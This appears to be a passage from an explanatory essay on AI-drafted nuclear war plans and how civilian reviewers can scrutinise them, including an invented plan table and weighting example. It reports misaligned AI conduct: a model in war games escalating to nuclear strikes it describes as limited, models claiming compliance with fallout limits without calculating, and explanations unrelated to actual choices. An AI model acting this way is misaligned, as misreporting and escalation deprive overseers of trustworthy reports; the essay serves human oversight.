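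Merged scores are more likely in a single plan generated by AI, and they could be harder to notice. The staff in Omaha had a formula for combining military and industrial points, which someone could have asked to see, but a language model can rank an airfield above a steelworks without one. The fault is easier to expose in a set of plans, because a reviewer can now ask for the best plan under several different priorities and compare them within the hour. He would first need to repeat the original request several times, because the plan might change even if the priorities did not.

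Software could help most with limits such as those on fallout. The planning staff delivered SIOP-63 even though it exceeded such a limit. An optimization program can treat the limit as absolute and report that no plan satisfies it. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it can generate a claim that a plan complies without calculating anything. This is less likely if a separate program calculates the doses and only someone outside the planning staff can change the limit.

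With AI, attacks that are limited in name only seem about as likely as before, and planners could produce them much faster. In one of Kenneth Payne's games, GPT-5.2 faced defeat at a deadline and chose an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", which it described as several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". An accident in the simulation then turned the attack into all-out war. Jensen and colleagues found little evidence that models distinguish between tactical and strategic nuclear strikes. Only two of the eight models answered significantly differently when a question mentioned one kind of strike instead of the other.

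AI makes approval by briefing both more likely and faster. People tend to trust computers too much, especially under stress, and Denzel has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as a substitute for a decision. At a hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI could pick targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). AI could also draft plans faster than people can review them. If a system drafts 200 options in a day and a careful review of each takes two hours, one reviewer needs ten 40-hour weeks to review them all.

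### What is different about a model

Institutional interests can still influence a war plan generated by AI, even though the model has no service budget to defend and no career that depends on a long target list. The company that sells the model has a commercial interest, and the officers who supply its target data and instructions belong to a service. The model may also have learned the services' habits from its training data. In Kenneth Payne's games, the models' reasoning about escalation ladders and credibility was much like that of Cold War strategists.

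AI's speed is an advantage because a president who finds an option too large could ask for a smaller one and see it the same day. Lin considers AI safer for choosing targets in advance than in real time, because people have time to review the results. An AI planner would therefore be most useful in peacetime, if officials used the time it saved to examine the plan.

Kistiakowsky could ask the officers in Omaha why they had overruled a calculation. A model will also give reasons, but they may have had nothing to do with its choice. However, a reviewer can ask a model the same question a hundred times, change one fact and see whether the answer changes, which no general would have tolerated. The results are better evidence of why the model made its choice than its own explanation.

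### Reviewing an invented plan

Suppose a president gives planners one sentence of guidance: "If Country A invades Country B, I must be able to order a limited nuclear attack that halts the invasion, spares A's cities and leaves its government able to end the war." An AI system drafts a plan, and a civilian reviewer receives this summary:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Army units and depots | 14 aiming points, 16 weapons |
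| Airfields | 12 aiming points, 16 weapons |
| Bridges and railways | 8 aiming points, 8 weapons |
| Command centers | 6 aiming points, 8 weapons |
| Average damage expectancy | 92% |
| Cities attacked | None |
| Fallout in friendly Country C | Within the limit at 11 of 12 monitor points |
| Overall score | 89 out of 100, the best of 200 plans |

He should ask:

1. Which of these targets must A lose for the invasion to stop, and who made that judgment? The 92 percent measures damage to the targets, and the army might keep advancing anyway.
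2. Which of the six command centers would A's government need in order to call a ceasefire?
3. How does the system define a city? How many people live within reach of the blast and fire at each aiming point, and how many would die if all 48 weapons worked?
4. By how much does the plan exceed the fallout limit at the twelfth monitor point, and who allowed it?
5. What would A's radar operators see, and why would they conclude that the attack was limited?
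6. How old is the latest image of each site, and has a person looked at it?
7. If the system drafts the plan ten more times from the same sentence, which aiming points appear every time?
8. What went into the score of 89, and which plan wins if the weights change?

For the last question, suppose the system scored each plan on military effect and restraint, then combined the scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The plan with 48 weapons scored 95 for effect and 75 for restraint. Another of the 200 plans used only 16 weapons and scored 75 for effect and 95 for restraint.

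| Weight on restraint | Score with 48 weapons | Score with 16 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 89 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 83 | 87 |

The larger plan ranks higher only if restraint gets less than half the weight. The president's sentence does not give a weight, so the system or someone who configured it must have supplied one. The reviewer should leave that choice to the president by showing him both plans and asking how much military effect he would give up for a smaller attack. Meanwhile, the reviewer can send the larger plan back because it breaks the fallout limit and may destroy the command centers that A's government would need to end the war.
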